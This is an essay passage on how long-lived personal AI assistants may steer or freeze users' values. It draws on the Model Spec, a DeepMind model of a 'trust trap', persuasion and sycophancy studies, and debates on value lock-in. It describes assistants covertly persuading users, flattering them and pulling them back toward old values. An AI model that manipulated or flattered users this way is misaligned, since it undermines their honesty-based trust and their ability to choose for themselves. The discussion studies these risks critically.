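The guidance that developers publish is the closest thing today's assistants have to written norms. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 version, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

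Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the five values that organise the updated guidance. Faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of the approach, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Honesty and transparency require, among other things, that a model be truthful about what it does.

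These principles count heavily against the persuasion case. An AI that worked on Ines's feelings would be hiding what it was doing and weakening her ability to choose for herself. The principles would be less decisive if the AI openly argued for the town. Good arguments can strengthen someone's understanding, and people may well want to hear the opinions of an assistant they have had for a long time.

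The new Spec also explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants. Ines's assistant would remember her order about the woods and what she said over the next 170 years. The order is excellent evidence of what she wanted at thirty. But the assistant can't learn from more evidence how much that should matter once she wants something else. Following her intent doesn't settle it either, because she has had both intentions.

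OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from earlier in 2026, explains why the company wants its models to follow a chain of command, covering the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to choose which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be judging morality for everyone. The same reasoning would count against an assistant deciding that Ines's new values are an improvement and encouraging them.

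Ranking instructions by who gave them doesn't settle a conflict between two instructions from the same user. The obvious extra rule, that a later instruction replaces an earlier one, gives the same answer whether Ines's values changed through her work on the council or because her assistant persuaded her.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version of the Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that several principles already lead to the same answer in many of the added examples, so these examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A more useful example would be one where a user's old and new values conflict and the assistant helped cause the change.

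## Assistants that hold people to their old values

Besides steering a person towards new values, an assistant can make it harder for her to leave the values she already has, even if nobody plans it. Suppose Ines joins the town council at eighty and enjoys it. Her AI has fifty years of evidence that she cares about wild places, so it shows her woodland news every morning, suggests a week of birdwatching when the council is meeting, and words its advice for a conservationist. Each of these is a reasonable guess about what she wants, but together they may keep her a conservationist for decades longer than she otherwise would have been. An AI with the initial-values target would do this by design, and one that keeps learning about her can also do it if it learns slowly.

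### The person, the picture and the world

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of this pull. It tracks three variables. $V$ is the person's values, represented as a point in a high-dimensional space. $M$ is the assistant's picture of those values. $E$, the environment, is the set of values that would serve the person best in present conditions, and it moves as those conditions change, for example when a farming society industrialises.

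The picture is a running average. At each step, the assistant keeps most of its old picture and mixes in a fraction $\lambda$ of what she values now. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the new picture is 90% old picture and 10% present Ines. In continuous time, with a dot for the rate of change, the equations of motion are

$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V)$$

$$\dot M=\lambda(V-M)$$

Here $w$ is how strongly experience pulls her towards the values that suit the world, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her. The assistant's pull begins only when she starts to change, because until then its picture matches her.

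Suppose the environment moves at a steady speed $v$. After a while the person and the picture move at that speed too, with the world in front, the person behind it and the picture last. The picture keeps up only if it trails her by $v/\lambda$, so the assistant pulls her back with a force of $\alpha v/\lambda$. The world has to overcome that and still move her at speed $v$, and it pulls harder the further behind she is. Her lag settles at

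$$\frac{1}{w}\left(v+\frac{\alpha v}{\lambda}\right)=\frac{(\alpha+\lambda)v}{\lambda w}$$

The table uses the model's default settings, $w=0.05$ and $v=0.002$ per step. The last column gives how long she would take, according to the two equations, to close half the gap after a sudden jump in the environment.

| Assistant's pull, α | Updating speed, λ | Steady lag | Steps behind | Steps to close half the gap after a jump |
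|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 40 | 27 |

A step can stand for any length of time. If each step were a month, a strong pull from an assistant that is slow to update its picture of her would make her values lag by ten years, compared with less than two years with no pull. The bottom row shows how much the lag shrinks when the assistant updates faster.

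She might not notice the lag. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the assistant's picture of her trails her by 0.02 however strong the pull is. People in the model use their assistants less as that gap grows, but at 0.02 they still use them 99.8% of the time. Someone 120 steps behind the world therefore relies on their assistant as readily as someone 40 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and note that flattery would hide even this small gap and so make the trap harder to escape.

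### Shocks and slow recoveries

The researchers also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants over 10,000 steps, in a space of 60 value dimensions. The assistant and the environment both pulled on each user, who also explored a little at random and moved towards the values of neighbours in a social network. The stronger the assistants' pull, the further users ended up from the environment.

In another set of simulations, the environment jumped by 0.8, as it might after a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis. Average utility falls as people's values get further from the environment, and the researchers counted the steps until it returned to 90% of its level before the jump. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger. The delays were worst when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1, and raising $\lambda$ removed much of the delay.

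One run had a jump of 1.5 at step 30 and stopped at step 150. People with a weak pull ($\alpha=0.1$) recovered quickly, while people with a strong one ($\alpha=0.5$) were still far from the environment at the end and still using their assistants heavily. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but they prove that any displacement eventually fades in their basic model if all the forces are positive, so this is slow recovery more than lock-in. At the default settings, about 37% of the gap would remain at the end of the run with the strong pull, against 6% with the weak one. The strong-pull gap would take roughly 375 steps to shrink to 5%. The difference between slow recovery and lock-in may mean little to someone with twenty years left, but Ines has time to catch up, at least if her environment stops changing.

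Tomašev and colleagues also tried weakening the pull whenever a person was out of step with the environment. This alone worked only temporarily, because the assistant's picture of her stayed near her old values and dragged her back once the pull returned. It worked better when the assistant also updated that picture faster during the disruption. But a real assistant would need to detect when she was out of step, and the researchers admit it would have to rely on indirect signs. An assistant that updates very fast can also mistake a bad week for a new value.

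Current assistants seem to have the opposite fault. *DynamicMem* (2026) tested several memory systems on user preferences that had changed. The best averaged 68% correct, and the others between 56% and 59%. Keeping an old fact and replacing it turned out to be separate skills. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four language models on how users want an assistant to behave, such as when it should ask before acting. It found that current memory systems can't reliably follow changes in those wishes. Both tests concern fairly small preferences, but an assistant that misses an explicit change in what someone wants from it will probably also miss a change of values that takes thirty years, though memory systems should improve a great deal in Ines's lifetime.

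### What the model takes for granted

Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but in their equations it is only the strength of the assistant's pull towards a person's past values. Their result therefore doesn't show that well-aligned assistants harm people. An assistant could know Ines perfectly and not pull her at all, or know her badly and pull hard. Unsurprisingly, people leave their old values more slowly when an assistant pulls them back. The more useful results are that the extra delay depends on the pull divided by the updating speed, and that the person may see nothing wrong.

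They connect alignment with influence because people presumably trust an assistant that fits them. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some chatbots had a memory of earlier conversations, some had a summary of the user's survey answers, and some had no information about the user. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close people found the chatbot more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Still, Ines might come to trust an assistant with a poor picture of her just because she uses it every day.

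A bigger assumption is that the environment determines which values are best, so any lag counts as a loss by definition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails if a society starts to abandon human rights, when holding on to older values could protect people. Their model treats that kind of shift the same way as a healthy change.

Suppose the environment jumps during a panic and jumps back 20 steps later. In the model, a person with no assistant has by then moved 63% of the way to the panicked values, and a person with the strong, slow assistant has moved only 20%. The second person scores worse in the model while the panic lasts, but most people looking back would probably think she had stayed level-headed. Whether the assistant's pull helps or harms Ines therefore depends on whether her new values are better than her old ones, or at least on whether she came to them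 in an acceptable way, and the equations represent neither.

### How much do assistants move people?

Most of the evidence on the size of $\alpha$ in real life concerns deliberate persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy questions with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. They later contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people answered, most of them after around ten months. Among those people, AI had initially moved agreement by 12.9 percentage points, of which 1.9 points remained. Human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had moved it by 7.3 points, and the remaining 0.4 was indistinguishable from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. A single conversation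 can therefore still have a small effect most of a year later.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36. Four in ten of the first group never encountered the subject, but the estimated effect on those who encountered the arguments was still only 0.068. The first group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less keen to keep using it.

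This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily reshape its users in secret. It applies less well to Ines, who talks about her woods constantly. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured also happened after the conversations had ended, while Ines's conversations are ongoing.

Studies that measure something closer to values are smaller. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas and then fill in a version of Schwartz's values questionnaire. Some first talked a dilemma through for up to ten minutes with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Compared with participants who read a fixed AI-written text, those who talked to the chatbot shifted towards personal concerns such as achievement, and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The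 shift had almost gone by the next dilemma, which they handled without AI. The conversations seem to have changed which values people had in mind, more than which values they held.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer-lasting effect. In the study, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was high and for strictness if it was low. Where it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again, even without a chatbot. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the study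 was small. Participants also re-rated the same acts they had discussed, so they may have changed their minds about those acts without changing their values.

None of these experiments tests whether an assistant pulls people back towards their old values. The closest research is on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and flattering them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. People preferred these chatbots and thought them unbiased.

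That supports the trust trap, but it only partly fits the equations. In the DeepMind model, the assistant pulls a person towards an average of her past values, whereas the agreeable chatbots pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. An agreeable assistant could push Ines at eighty either way, depending on which of her interests she talks about. If she complains about a dull council meeting, it may agree that she belongs in the woods, but if she comes home pleased with the council, it may speed up the change in her values.

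Using AI can also change what people want from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that after a month of daily use, the share of people who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a human rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The rise came almost entirely from people who had talked with the AI about personal or freely chosen subjects.

Small individual effects could add up if an AI learns from the people it influences. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of users and one AI who are all estimating some fact. The AI learns from the users' opinions, and they treat its answer as independent evidence, so everyone counts their own opinion twice. With $N$ members including the AI, the group becomes permanently confident in a false answer if

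$$(N-1)\,a\,b>1$$

where $a$ is how much the AI trusts each user and $b$ is how much each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. For 100 users and one AI, it is enough for both to be above 0.1. Unlike the DeepMind model, this one produces real lock-in, because new evidence no longer corrects the error.

Qiu and colleagues also found that, in real conversations with GPT models, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, though in other cases it increased. A new version may also attract different users or uses, so the drops are suggestive at best. The formula also applies only if there is a true answer for the group to miss, and a question like "how much do woods matter?" may not have one.

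### When fewer people die

Societies can change their values without anyone changing their mind, because people with old views die and people with new ones grow up. *Detecting Cultural Change* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) describes an analysis of 183 questions that the same Americans answered repeatedly in a large survey between 2006 and 2014. For about 40% of the questions, there was no sign that people lastingly changed their answers, and for most of the rest the signs were weak. Adults' answers mostly seem to vary around a settled view. People did appear to be changing their minds on some questions about gay rights.

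*Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* uses data from the World Values Survey. Of the attitudes it examined, those to homosexuality changed most consistently across the many countries surveyed. The replacement of older generations by younger ones explained a considerable part of the variation in some of the opinions that moved most steadily, though how much replacement matters depends on the subject.

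Much longer lives would slow this down. Suppose, as an extreme case, that nobody ever changes their mind about some reform. If 20% of people alive today support it, and 80% of people born from now on will, support reaches half when the two groups are equal in size. If everybody lives for 80 years and the population is steady, with equal numbers at every age, that takes 40 years. On Bostrom's assumption about death rates, with just enough births to replace the dead, it takes about 970 years, because that is when half of today's people would have died.

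The delay depends on births as well as deaths. If people kept having as many children as before, newcomers would outnumber the original population after about 78 years, but by then the population would have nearly doubled. A long-lived society that stopped having children to save room would give up one of the main ways its values change.

A society where hardly anybody died would have to rely more on living people revising their views, and an assistant that pulls people back to their old values slows that process. Ines at two hundred has a very long record for an assistant to pull her back to, while a newborn has none. The DeepMind simulations leave out births and deaths. The researchers call this a limitation that restricts their results to changes within a generation, but the omission would distort the results less in a society with so few deaths.

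The slowdown could also spread to institutions. In an extension of the model, laws and customs respond partly to outside forces, which would move them at speed $u$, and partly to what the average person values. If $\kappa$ is how fast they follow the average person, the whole society moves at

$$\frac{u}{1+\frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

With $\kappa$ and $w$ equal and $\lambda$ at 0.1, that is $u/2$ without any pull from assistants, $u/3$ with a pull of 0.1, and $u/7$ with a pull of 0.5. People who lag behind hold back their institutions, which then give them less reason to change. This might even comfort someone like Ines, since a society that changes more slowly is less likely to alienate her.

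### Lock-in or drift?

Whether slower change is bad depends on how good the present values are. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that we should be very worried about freezing them. The economist Robin Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, quotes the argument at length. Developers can copy an AI exactly and move it to new hardware, so an AI with a ruler's goals could keep enforcing them long after the ruler died. If one set of values became dominant worldwide, no rival would be left to displace it. Since nobody has good reason to think that moral progress is finished, MacAskill wants humanity to spend centuries, if necessary, on a "long reflection" before it does anything irreversible.

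Personal assistants that hold billions of people to their old values would also work against this, though less strongly than a world government would. Each assistant pulls its user towards her own past values, so people could stay different from one another while they all changed slowly. Tomašev and colleagues show that uniformity becomes more likely if the developer also ties every assistant's picture of its user's values to one fixed set of company values. The assistants then constantly pull everyone towards the same values, even people who never meet, and the pull doesn't weaken when people stop changing.

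MacAskill doesn't want to leave values to drift either. A culture can spread because it has more children or a better army, and neither makes its morals better. He therefore accepts what he calls the lock-in paradox, that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in. This is the best general case for protecting values from drift. It also applies to individuals, since Ines could lose her love of the woods through isolation or fashion without ever having thought about it.

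Hanson replies that living for ever doesn't keep values stable, since firms, cities and nations outlive their members and still change a great deal. That seems right, and Ines is an example. The reply is weaker against an AI built to preserve particular values. Hanson also objects that any authority strong enough to hold back competition during a long reflection could impose its own values instead, which is more worrying for MacAskill.

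Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* disputes MacAskill's historical claim of "early plasticity, later rigidity" and objects to a movement acting as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. The objection about consent also applies to AI developers. A company partly decides how fast its users' values can change when it chooses how quickly its assistants update and how persuasive they are, and its users probably did not vote on those choices.

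A review in Prospect that is sympathetic to MacAskill suggests protecting "meta-values" such as reason, reflection and empathy, rather than any particular moral view. An assistant that followed this advice would remind Ines of her old views about the woods without holding her to them, and would make sure she kept hearing from people who disagreed with her current views.

She could also stop caring about reflection. If she joined a community that prized obedience, an assistant that kept asking her to reconsider would again be holding her to an old value. This is easier to defend than pulling her towards woodland, because she can think things over and still decide to stay in the community, but if she gives up thinking things over, she may never seriously consider leaving.
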